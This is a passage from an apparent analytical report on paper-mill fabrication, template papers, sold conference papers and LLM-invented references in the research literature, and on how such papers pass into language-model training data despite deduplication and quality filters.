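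The flagged papers are a mixture of mill papers that the detector caught and sound papers that it flagged by mistake. If *p* is the true prevalence, then:

flagged share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first test, sensitivity was 239/276, or 0.866, and specificity was 263/275, or 0.956. The formula gives (0.0987 + 0.956 − 1) / (0.866 + 0.956 − 1), which is 6.7%. In the second test, sensitivity was 0.872 and specificity was 0.991, which gives an estimate of 10.4%. The two sensitivities are almost equal, so nearly all of the difference between the estimates comes from the 3.5-percentage-point difference in specificity.

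The share of flagged papers that really come from mills is the test's sensitivity times the prevalence of mill papers, divided by the share of all papers that the test flags. This is 59% with the first test's figures and 92% with the second's.

The same detector would do much worse in a field where only 1% of papers come from mills. Out of 10,000 papers, 100 would come from mills, and the detector would catch about 87 of them. At the first test's specificity, it would also flag 432 of the 9,900 sound papers, so only 17% of the flagged papers would come from mills. Using the share of flagged papers as the prevalence would give 5.2%, about five times the true figure. At the second test's specificity, the detector would flag 86 sound papers, and half of the flagged papers would come from mills.

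| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Estimated prevalence in cancer research | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Share of flagged cancer papers that come from mills | 59% | 92% |
| Same share in a field with 1% prevalence | 17% | 50% |

Scancar and colleagues give their own example, in which about 70% of flagged papers come from mills. They assume a prevalence of 10%, and the 70% figure matches the first test's error rates. But those error rates and that prevalence together don't fit the data, because the model would have flagged 12.6% of cancer papers instead of 9.87%.

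Both specificity estimates are uncertain. Twelve false alarms among 275 papers could reflect an underlying false-alarm rate from about 2.5% to 7.5%, which would put the prevalence from about 9% down to 3%. The second test is large enough to avoid this problem, but both tests used unusual comparison papers. Most came from Nordic institutions or from four leading journals, including *Cell*, because the team wanted papers that were very unlikely to be fake. The first set also included highly cited Taiwanese papers and only 101 papers from Chinese institutions, all from the four leading journals.

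The tests therefore included almost no ordinary papers from Chinese hospitals, yet 68% of the papers the model flagged came from China. It flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers. If the model mistakes honest papers from Chinese hospitals for mill work more often than honest Nordic ones, the true prevalence could be well below both estimates.

The team replies that the model does not seem biased against Chinese authors, because they wrote 90% of the mill papers it missed but only 47% of all the test papers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because half of the test papers were comparison papers, and probably few of those had Chinese authors. If so, Chinese authors wrote about 90% of the mill papers, and they would have written about the same share of the missed ones even if the model ignored nationality.

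The model flagged only 2% of American papers, which is better evidence in its favour. Its specificity on those papers must therefore be at least 98%. At the first test's false-alarm rate, it would have flagged more than 4% of them even if none were fake. A prevalence near 10% in cancer research is plausible if the model is equally accurate on ordinary Chinese papers, but only a test on such papers could show whether it is.

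### How fast the output of mills is growing

Richardson and colleagues also estimated that the number of suspected mill papers published each year doubled every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retractions and 15 years for scientific papers as a whole. These doubling times correspond to annual growth of about 59% for suspected mill papers, 23% for retractions and 5% for the whole literature.

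On these figures, the mills' share of the literature would double every 20 months. A share of 2% in 2022 would reach 100% in about 2031, so growth has to slow well before then. Richardson and colleagues extrapolated the trends and estimated that journals will eventually retract only about a quarter of suspected mill papers. Removing whole journals from the main indexes will not help much either, because only about 10% of the suspected papers will ever be in a journal that an index has dropped. Luis Amaral, a co-author, compared these efforts to emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon, in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025).

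Some of the measured growth may come from investigators looking harder. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud on this scale may always have existed and only recently come to light. The cancer study is a useful check because it applied the same detector to every year. The share of papers it flagged rose about fifteenfold in two decades, doubling roughly every five years. That confirms a large increase, but one much slower than the measured growth.

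The cancer figures could understate or overstate growth. If many of the early flags were false alarms, the real growth was faster. But the model was trained mainly on papers published between 2013 and 2023, so it may miss the work of older mills, which would mean the real growth was slower.

### Template papers from open health databases

Some mass-produced papers use real data. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes health records that anyone can download. An author can pick one factor, such as a blood measurement, and test whether it is associated with one disease. With suitable software, the author can then change the factor or the disease and quickly produce another paper.

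Suchak and colleagues counted formulaic research papers in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025). They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Many examined a single factor in isolation, although the conditions they studied, such as depression and heart disease, have many causes.

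Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, extended the search to 36 health and biomedical data sources. They used publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast later years, and looked for datasets whose 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% range. Nine datasets exceeded it, including NHANES, UK Biobank and the US Food and Drug Administration's database of reported drug side effects. There were 23,005 papers from these nine datasets in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. The excess is only about 0.2% of a year's scientific output, but it is half of the 2025 papers from those datasets.

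The titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US database of death records and other health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years.

These papers can add many false findings to the literature even when every number in them is genuine. Suppose researchers test 1,000 pairs of a factor and a disease, and only 50 pairs are truly linked. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real link and a 5% risk of a false positive, they will find 40 real links and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the positive results would be wrong. A single researcher who ran all 1,000 tests could apply a stricter statistical threshold, but when a thousand authors each run one test, readers can't see the problem in any individual paper, and journals tend to receive mainly the positive results.

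Drug safety is a particular worry. The side-effect database collects voluntary reports, so it cannot show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. A badly designed paper based on these reports could still frighten patients away from a useful medicine.

The excess of 11,577 is not a count of bad papers, because research on a dataset can grow for good reasons, and UK Biobank has released a lot of new data. The titles of UK Biobank papers also changed far less than those of papers on the other eight datasets, which weakens the case that mills are exploiting it. Spick and colleagues cannot tell from publication counts whether a mill wrote a given paper or a single researcher produced it with a language model. Most of the growth in papers based on TriNetX, a commercial database of patient records, came from the United States, and the team links that growth to medical schools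 there.

Other template papers are redundant but not wrong. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* discusses whether there is anything original in papers that republish extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the toll of illness in each country.

*Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers have stopped considering studies based on NHANES alone, but the thousands of papers already in print remain. Standard detectors are unlikely to find these papers because they rarely contain tortured phrases, and they analyze real data, so there is no invented experiment to detect. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From* (2026) warns researchers who compile medical evidence that their searches will probably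 return these papers alongside sound ones. Spick and colleagues expect AI models trained on these papers to repeat the false findings, though they did not test any model.

### Why one global percentage misleads

Mill papers are concentrated in certain topics, even within a single branch of biology. Richardson and colleagues compared six areas of RNA research that are similar in size and have all grown recently. Journals retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, but up to about 4% of papers in two other areas, microRNAs in cancer and long non-coding RNAs. Neither of these kinds of RNA carries instructions for making proteins.

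Closer scrutiny of the suspicious areas could have caused some of the forty-fold gap in retractions, so the team also counted published corrections of errors. The correction rate was between 1.5% and 2.5% in all six areas, which suggests that authors and journals revisit papers about equally often in each, and that the gap mostly reflects a real difference in fraud.

The cancer study shows a similar pattern. Its model flagged 22% of papers on stomach cancer and 20% of those on liver cancer, but less than 2% of those on health policy, epidemiology or end-of-life care. It also flagged 67% of the cancer papers in one journal, *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*.

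Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious records among the more than 18,000 at *PLOS ONE*, a large general science journal. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of those it later retracted. PLOS told Retraction Watch that the researchers could study its journal because it names each article's editor, and that the problem affects the whole industry.

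An overall prevalence of 2% could mean that 2% of papers in every field come from paper mills, or that 20% do in a tenth of the literature and none do in the rest. In the second case, an AI model asked about microRNAs in liver cancer would draw on literature in which one paper in five was suspect, while a model asked about astronomy might draw on no mill papers. The prevalence among papers on the specific question matters more than the overall figure, but for most questions nobody has measured it.

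The cancer results also cannbe used to estimate prevalence in other fields. The model flagged less than 2% of papers on health policy, the category in that study closest to writing on AI governance. Using the second test's error rates, this implies a prevalence below about 1.3%. But the model was trained on mill papers that mostly describe laboratory work, so it may miss fabricated policy papers. It also flagged less than 2% of epidemiology papers, although epidemiology is the field where template papers have multiplied.

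## Fabrication in computing research and in writing on AI policy and safety

Computing is the closest field to AI in which researchers have counted suspect papers on a large scale. They have also traced papers from a mill's advertisement to publication and checked whether cited works exist. Writing on AI policy and safety has had far less scrutiny, and most of what is known about fabrication there comes from neighbouring fields and from a few documents that somebody happened to check.

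### Conference papers advertised for sale

Many computer scientists value conferences more than journals, and each conference publishes its accepted papers as proceedings. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) searched IEEE proceedings for papers that mills had offered for sale on social media. IEEE sponsors more than 2,000 conferences a year and publishes about 350,000 papers from them.

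Kunešová said in INFO.zcu's *Unscrupulous practices of paper mills* that the researchers spent several months searching sites such as Facebook, LinkedIn and Instagram for phrases that sellers use. One Facebook advertisement, which China Science Daily described in August 2026, offered authorship of a conference paper on managing soil fertility with online technology, at about $87 for first author or $64 for fifth.

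The team collected 4,407 different advertised titles from more than 200 channels. They used partly automated methods to compare them with titles in IEEE proceedings, judged the candidates themselves, and kept only exact or nearly exact matches. In the first version of the study, from April 2026, they identified 1,720 papers in 286 proceedings. Such papers made up 23.51% of all papers at the worst-affected conference. A later version raised the total to 2,062 papers in 366 proceedings, or 47% of the advertised titles.

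The true number of sold papers is almost certainly higher. Sellers delete many advertisements after a few weeks or months, so the team probably saw only some of them. Yagmur Ozturk, one of the researchers, says in *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés* (Berroir, 2026) that they used only offers in English and that social networks popular in China might have given somewhat different results. Sales arranged in private leave no advertisement to find. Mills also change titles and target journals, as Retraction Watch notes, so some of the 2,345 unmatched titles may have appeared under another name or with another publisher.

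The count could also be too high, because two honest papers in a narrow field can have almost the same title by coincidence. The investigators in Retraction Watch's *Revealed* (2021) therefore treated a matching title as only one indicator among many. The IEEE papers have other oddities that make coincidence an unlikely explanation for most of them. Their authors often come from different countries or institutions and have never worked together before, and many of their citations are irrelevant. An unusual number have exactly six authors (up to 73% of papers at some IEEE conferences). Abalkina suspects that this is because IEEE's web pages effectively limit how many names readers see, so buyers don't want to pay to be listed seventh.

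Journalists at *Nature* did a similar search but matched a much smaller share of advertised papers to publications. They reviewed advertisements for about 400 articles and found 53 published under matching titles, according to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*. One possible reason for the difference is that some conference sellers advertise papers that organisers have already accepted, so publication is nearly certain.

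### IEEE's retractions and its 0.06%

By August 2026 IEEE had retracted 66 of the 2,062 papers. The mass retraction followed on 23 October, and IEEE announced it five days later, according to the Russian magazine *Nauka i Zhizn*. 王 reports that all 1,417 papers in the mass retraction were on the researchers' list and that their retraction notices describe them as possibly sold. By then IEEE had retracted 1,622 papers from the list, or 79%. This strongly supports the matching method, since a publisher has little reason to retract papers in bulk unless its own review supports the accusation.

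IEEE said the retracted papers were less than 0.06% of its conference output over six years, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review* (2026). That figure covers a single batch of retractions and doesn't measure how common mill papers are. Six years at 350,000 papers a year is 2.1 million papers, though IEEE's percentage implies a slightly larger total. The full list of 2,062 papers is about 0.1% of the 2.1 million, and it includes only papers that somebody advertised publicly, in English, under a title that barely changed.

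Only 109 conferences had five or more of the listed papers, and 95 of those conferences took place in India. More than 90% of the listed papers had at least one Indian author, partly because many mills operate in India and Indian students and staff face strict publication targets. Listed papers made up over 10% of the proceedings at conferences that had at least 25 of them, and over 20% at three conferences.

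Tortured phrases show the same clustering. *Year after year* (2024) examined 3,848 conference papers from 2008 to 2023 that each contained at least five such phrases. One IEEE conference in 2022 published 44 of these papers, which made up 17% of its proceedings. The Association for Computing Machinery, another large computing publisher, published 45 in total, with no more than four at any one conference. The study also found 172 conference series that had published at least two such papers in at least two different years, so the organisers had evidently not fixed the problem after the first time. Richardson and colleagues applied their own analysis to IEEE and found hundreds of conferences with abnormally high shares of retracted or flagged papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud*.

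These conferences are vulnerable because a local institution, rather than IEEE, often organises the event and the peer review, and IEEE may receive only the finished papers. IEEE can inspect the reviewing but usually does so only after a problem comes up.

Kunešová told INFO.zcu that she does not expect paper mills to get into the very best conferences on a large scale, because competition is fierce and mills prefer venues likely to accept their papers. Much of the peer-reviewed research on AI safety appears at leading machine-learning conferences, so the level of fabrication in the worst IEEE proceedings probably does not indicate the level in that research. A search engine or training corpus may still include both kinds of proceedings.

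The sold papers also seem to contain little that a model could learn as fact. Ozturk describes generic text, irrelevant examples and graphs that convey no information. Kunešová is more worried about their content, and says many mill papers are plagiarised or report experiments that never took place. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 2,062 contain a specific false claim.

### What retraction records leave out

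Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science. Less than 2% of them involved direct misconduct over authorship, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). A retraction notice can list several reasons. About seven in ten notices mentioned problems with peer review, and roughly a third of retractions in computer science and AI cited computer-generated text.

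Sokolov thinks authorship may be sold more often than retraction notices show, because publishers give the reasons they can prove and most sales take place in private conversations. The IEEE case supports him. Two per cent of 15,000 retractions is 300, and IEEE issued nearly five times as many in one batch after outsiders had collected the advertisements. Buying co-authorship is also easy. In an experiment by Novaator, the science section of Estonia's public broadcaster, it took a few WhatsApp messages, 20 days and $800 to secure co-authorship of a paper ready for publication.

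Sokolov's records are therefore useful for learning what publishers notice, but like other retraction figures, they cannot show how much of the literature comes from mills.

### An audit of 111 million references

It is much easier to check whether a cited work exists than whether somebody paid for a place on an author list. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) host preprints. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed biomedical papers, of which the team sampled 10%.

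They looked for invented references in four steps:

1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from OpenAlex and a similar catalogue, Semantic Scholar. It found 95.1% of the titles.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out references that were probably not academic works, such as news articles. Removing these cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
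3. The team extracted the remaining titles more carefully and searched the index again, which cut the share to 1.54%.
4. They looked up what was left in Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a matching record or showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title.

The references that failed all four steps were not all invented. Some were genuine works missing from the databases, and others had titles that the software had misread. But the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as the normal rate of error and attributed the excess to language models. They used a regression, but the basic idea is a subtraction:

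invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

If 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% have none today, the estimated share of invented references is 0.4%. This method estimates how common invented references are across a literature, but it does not identify which ones are invented, so it cannot show that a particular paper contains any.

| Collection | Papers | References | Invented share, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
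|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly number for PubMed Central is scaled up from the sample to the whole collection. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

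SSRN's rate works out to one invented reference in 52, about five times the rate on arXiv. This matters here because legal scholars and social scientists often post their work on AI governance there. The SSRN rate is less certain, however. The 767 invented references imply a sample of only about 40,000 SSRN references for that month, compared with about 860,000 from arXiv, and the method works poorly in fields where citations leave out titles.

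### How reliable the audit is

Zhao and colleagues believe they have underestimated the problem, and their method does miss some invented references. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. The Google Scholar step also lets through invented works that several papers have cited. This loophole is growing because Google Scholar increasingly lists works that exist only in other papers' references.

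Indexing delays could create a bias in the opposite direction and explain part of the late rise. A preprint from August 2025 cites some work from that summer, which the databases may not have indexed when the team searched them, while the works cited in a 2021 preprint had years to appear there.

It is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because invented references are more common where people use language models more. Across arXiv's subfields, the estimated rate of invented references correlated at 0.44 with the estimated use of language models in writing, and individual papers showed a similar pattern. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is when AI search tools and AI research assistants started to supply citations automatically.

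Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of affected papers rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. That is hard to reconcile with the *Lancet* audit, which found one affected paper in 277, or 0.36%. Even the lowest estimate is more than five times the *Lancet* figure. An audit that counts only confirmed cases will produce a lower figure than a statistical estimate of the excess, but it isn't clear that this explains the whole gap.

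### Who cites works that do not exist

Zhao and colleagues found that most papers with invented references have only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. A developer therefore could not solve the problem by deleting a small number of papers full of invented references.

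SSRN is a partial exception. The share of its papers with no match for at least half their references rose by 2 percentage points, twenty times the rise on arXiv. Some SSRN papers may therefore be largely machine-written, though the team did not read them to check.

Authors who cite invented works tend to be inexperienced. On arXiv, the last-named author had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than counterparts on similar papers. On SSRN the figure was 73%, and about half had published nothing. By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as everyone else. Small teams had higher rates of invented citations than large ones, perhaps because fewer people read the manuscript.

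The invented works are often credited to well-known researchers. When a credited name matched a real researcher's, that person had on average 69% more publications than the researchers named in genuine references from the same month and field. A familiar name makes an invented reference more convincing to a reader who knows the field, and probably makes a model more likely to treat it as real.

### Moderation and peer review

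Moderators at arXiv decide whether a submission is suitable before it appears. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators do not systematically check references, so they presumably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. Still, 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv were in papers that the moderators accepted.

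arXiv has since made its rules stricter. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The section had been receiving large numbers written with language models. This rule is especially relevant to AI policy, where many papers are reviews or position papers. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear evidence of unchecked model output, such as invented references. After the ban, they must get each paper through peer review before posting it. The effect of these rules is unknown because the audit's data end in August 2025.

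Peer review catches few invented references. The team found the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The true figure may be somewhat lower if some of the unmatched references were obscure but genuine works, which journals had no reason to remove. Rates were clearly lower in the most prestigious tenth of biomedical journals and clearly higher in the least prestigious tenth, but there was no steady trend in between.

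Invented references also appear in papers at the best AI conferences, although paper mills rarely target these conferences. Zhao and colleagues cite a search by GPTZero, an AI-text detection company, that found 100 invented references in papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They also cite a study that found about 300 papers with such references at the main conferences on language processing.

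### What an invented reference reveals about a paper

An invented reference proves that nobody read the cited work, because the work does not exist. The sentence citing it is unsupported but may still be true, since models often attach invented sources to common knowledge. The paper's own experiments may also be sound.

A fabricated reference gives a reader reason to trust the rest of the paper less, because somebody who did not check one reference probably did not check the others, or the sentences a model wrote around them. The high rate of fabricated references among the manuscripts that arXiv rejected is consistent with this.

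The harm from an invented reference depends on the kind of paper. Most references in a report of an experiment provide background, and the reader can judge the result from the data. In a policy paper without data, the references are most of the evidence. A 1.91% rate of invented references on SSRN could therefore be more harmful than the same rate in a physics collection.

Checking that a work exists is also not enough. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a conference paper that cited an article nobody could find in the place given. A document with the same title was on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload papers, but it had bullet points instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. It was uploaded on the day of the conference paper's submission deadline, and the same account later added 40 similar papers. An automatic check would have found the title and passed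 the reference.

Zhao and colleagues consider citing a real source for something it does not contain to be a more common fault, and one that is harder to detect. Nobody has a reliable way to find such citations on a large scale.

### Invented references in government reports

Governments have published invented references too. In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released a report on the causes of childhood disease. Journalists at NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that seven of its more than 500 sources did not seem to exist. That is about 1.4%, a little below the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for SSRN. One of the seven was a paper on teenage anxiety credited to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

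The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model, and Deloitte agreed to return part of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed, but readers of the first version could not tell which findings depended on the invented sources.

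The case closest to AI governance is from South Africa. In April 2026 its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft national AI policy after News24 reported that it cited academic articles that do not exist. Malatsi said the most likely explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

In all three cases an outsider found the problem after publication. Zhao and colleagues suspect that invented references are more common in government reports than in science, because government reports have no comparable system for checking references. This is plausible but untested. Journalists pick documents that are prominent or already controversial, so these three cases cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

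### The materials-discovery preprint

The best-known suspect paper in recent AI policy debate is *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted on arXiv in late 2024. The case had nothing to do with paper mills or invented references. The paper described an experiment in which a large American company supposedly gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials. According to the paper, the company introduced the tool to research teams in random order, so that comparing the teams would show its effect.

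The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. It also reported that the most productive scientists gained far more than the rest, and that 82% of the scientists said they were less satisfied with their work. Economists had little other evidence on how AI affects research inside a company, and this paper had precise numbers on productivity, inequality and job satisfaction. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it publicly, and newspapers covered the results.

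In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who alerted MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May that it had no confidence in the origin or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv to withdraw the paper, noting that it was already affecting discussions and forecasts of AI's effect on science. MIT did not publish its findings because of student privacy rules, so the public record supports calling the data untrustworthy but does not show exactly what was wrong with them.

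The detectors used on mill papers probably would not have caught this paper. It was fluent, it had a single author at a famous university, and the problem was not in its references. It was exposed by a reader who knew enough about materials research to doubt the story. By then people had been citing the results for months, and a withdrawal notice on arXiv does not correct the articles and reports that repeat them.

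### Counting fabrication in AI safety and governance

Nobody appears to have published a count of fabricated papers or invented references in AI safety or AI governance. The closest figures are the rates for arXiv and SSRN, but AI safety papers are a small part of arXiv, and AI governance papers are a small part of SSRN.

Estimates based on journals are a poor substitute, because much of the field's writing never appears in a journal. Researchers post preprints on arXiv and essays on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and AI companies publish their own reports on the models they release. No journal editor can retract a forum post or company report, so an absence of retractions would not be evidence of their quality.

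Few employers or universities count a forum post towards a degree or promotion, so paper mills have little reason to produce one. They have more reason to produce papers on fashionable topics, such as AI ethics, for weaker conferences and journals. Invented references are probably a bigger risk in writing on AI policy and safety than bought authorship, since anyone who writes with a language model can add them by accident, and many posts and reports receive no formal review.

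Company reports have a clear provenance because a named company vouches for them, but outsiders often cannot repeat the tests without access to the model and the internal data. A false result could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, even if the company reported it in good faith. A count of fabricated papers would not include good-faith errors.

A useful count is still feasible. The easiest first step would be to search the titles that mills have advertised, including the 4,407 from the IEEE study, for terms such as "AI governance" and "AI safety". This would take an afternoon and show whether mills sell such papers at all.

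Checking for invented references would take more work. A team could apply Zhao and colleagues' method to a sample of the field's papers from before and after 2023. If the share of unmatched references had risen from 1% to 1.4%, the team would need about 12,000 references from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 30 references per paper, the arXiv average, that is about 400 papers from each period. The team would actually need more, because papers with invented references tend to contain several.

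The method would also have to change, because it discards non-academic references, which include many of this field's most important sources. Someone would have to check the cited web pages and company reports separately, using web archives to distinguish pages that have disappeared from pages that never existed.

Invented data are the hardest to count, since a person has to ask the authors for their records. But a modest sample could rule out a high rate. If auditors examined *n* randomly chosen studies thoroughly and found no fabrication, the highest prevalence *p* compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, would satisfy:

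(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 randomly sampled studies were all free of fabrication, the prevalence would be at most about 1%. Auditors with less time could start with the empirical studies that governments and other researchers cite most. The materials-discovery preprint would have been one of thousands of papers eligible for a random sample, but it would have been near the top of a list ranked by citations.

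## How fabricated papers get into training data and search indexes

Once a journal, conference or repository puts a fabricated paper online, the paper can enter a language model's training data alongside genuine ones, because developers collect millions of documents without anyone reading each one. Several steps between publication and training could remove it, but most of them exist for other purposes, such as removing unreadable text.

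### How developers collect papers

The broadest source is the web. According to Snoswell and colleagues, Common Crawl holds millions of gigabytes of pages, which can include journal sites and researchers' own homepages. Some developers also crawl specifically for papers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes a crawler that starts from academic sites and paper repositories and collects PDFs, which software converts to text. This produced 156 million documents after deduplication. Such a crawler collects whatever a site offers, so the main check on a fabricated paper is the site's own screening before posting it.

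Other developers download ready-made collections. *K2-V2* (2025) describes another open model, whose training data include arXiv, PubMed, the philosophy archive PhilPapers and S2ORC, a set of full paper texts from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a family of models for scientific text, trained on the S2ORC release of 13 March 2026 and every abstract in Semantic Scholar's database.

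These collections often derive from one another. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) takes many of its papers from peS2o, which comes from S2ORC, which comes from Semantic Scholar. A fabricated paper in Semantic Scholar can therefore be copied into all three. If Semantic Scholar later deletes the paper, it remains in the copies already made.

Kandpal and colleagues investigated where their documents came from for legal reasons. They kept only text that was in the public domain or openly licensed, and they rejected OpenAlex because they did not trust its licence information. Checking a paper's licence does not establish whether its experiment took place. Hindawi, which retracted thousands of paper-mill articles in 2023, was an open-access publisher, so a licence check would do little to keep its papers out.

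Some developers also pay publishers for access to their papers. In 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced such a deal with Microsoft. Retracted papers should be easiest to exclude from licensed data, since a publisher knows which papers it has retracted. The contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any require this.

### Removing duplicates

The same document often appears at several web addresses, and a model that sees it many times may memorise it. Developers therefore remove near-copies. *SciLaD* (2025), which describes a large dataset of scientific papers, uses a common method called MinHash. The software splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity of two documents is then:

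similarity = sequences found in both / sequences found in either

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long, so MinHash reduces each one to a short list of numbers (112 for SciLaD), and overlapping documents tend to have matching numbers. SciLaD's settings target documents that are at least 75% similar.

Deduplication removes exact copies of a fabricated paper, which limits how often the same fake appears in training data, but it does not work on papers written from a template. Each word belongs to five overlapping five-word sequences, so a mill that changes one word in ten, evenly spaced, changes half of the sequences. If two papers of equal length share half their sequences, their similarity is 0.5 / (2 − 0.5), or 33%, far below the threshold for duplicates. A text spinner usually changes more than that, so the software would keep the original and every reworded version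 as separate documents.

Duplicate removal can also discard the copy of a paper that is labelled "retracted". That copy is almost identical to an unlabelled one, and the method has no rule for keeping the labelled version.

### Why quality filters do not test truth

Developers next remove text they consider poor, often with simple rules. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes a pipeline for scientific documents that discards files under 8 kilobytes, text that is more than half garbled, and anything not in English. Olmo 3's filters drop documents that are more than 30% tables or 20% numbers. An honest paper full of data is probably more likely to exceed these limits than a vague fake.

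Software can test legibility very well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a page filter that catches 96.5% of the pages it should remove and wrongly discards only 0.06% of clean ones. No detector of fabricated papers is nearly as accurate. Paper-mill manuscripts are usually clean, complete documents in English, so they pass legibility filters.

K2-V2's pipeline also filters text by how probable its individual words are. This can remove strings of random characters, but it cannot detect most tortured phrases, because they are odd combinations of ordinary words, such as "counterfeit consciousness".

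More elaborate filters try to measure quality itself. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that "high-quality" has no clear definition for pretraining data. In practice it often means similarity to a collection that the developer already likes. *DataComp-LM* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Choose some reference text and label it as good.
2. Take ordinary web pages and label them as bad.
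3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score every document by the probability, according to the classifier, that it belongs with the reference text.
5. Keep the documents that score above a chosen percentile.

The labels record only which collection a document came from. If someone changed "the drug reduced tumour growth" to "the drug increased tumour growth" throughout a genuine paper, the two versions would have almost the same vocabulary and structure, so they would get almost the same score, although at most one could be right. If the reference text is scholarly, a fabricated paper should score well, because its producer imitated scholarly writing to get past an editor.

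The survey also describes using a language model trained on the reference text to measure how predictable each new document is. Documents with tortured phrases should score worse, because those word combinations are unlikely. But formulaic prose is easy to predict, so this method may also favour papers written from templates and could rank a mill paper above an original one.

A third option is to have a capable model read and rate each document. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) used a small model to remove clearly defective arXiv papers, which left 1.8 million. For part of the dataset, a stronger model then scored those papers and kept 356,000. A model that follows the argument could detect an impossible method or a conclusion that contradicts the results. However, it can judge a paper only from its text, and ChatGPT gave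 high ratings to some retracted papers in Thelwall's earlier test.

### What developers document

The table lists checks that developers describe for the scientific part of their data.

| Model or corpus | Source of the papers | Examples of what the filters check |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Crawl of academic sites and repositories | Duplicates, personal information, language, share of tables and numbers |
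| *K2-V2* | arXiv, PubMed, S2ORC, PhilPapers | Language, length, presence of a title and abstract, word probability |
| Kandpal and colleagues | peS2o, PubMed Central, arXiv | Licence |
| *Data Darwinism Part I* | PDFs of scientific documents | File size, garbled text, language, document type |
| *SciTBERT* | S2ORC, Semantic Scholar abstracts | Language |
| *Unfolding Scientific Papers* | arXiv | Malformed text, duplicates, overlap with test questions, a model's rating |

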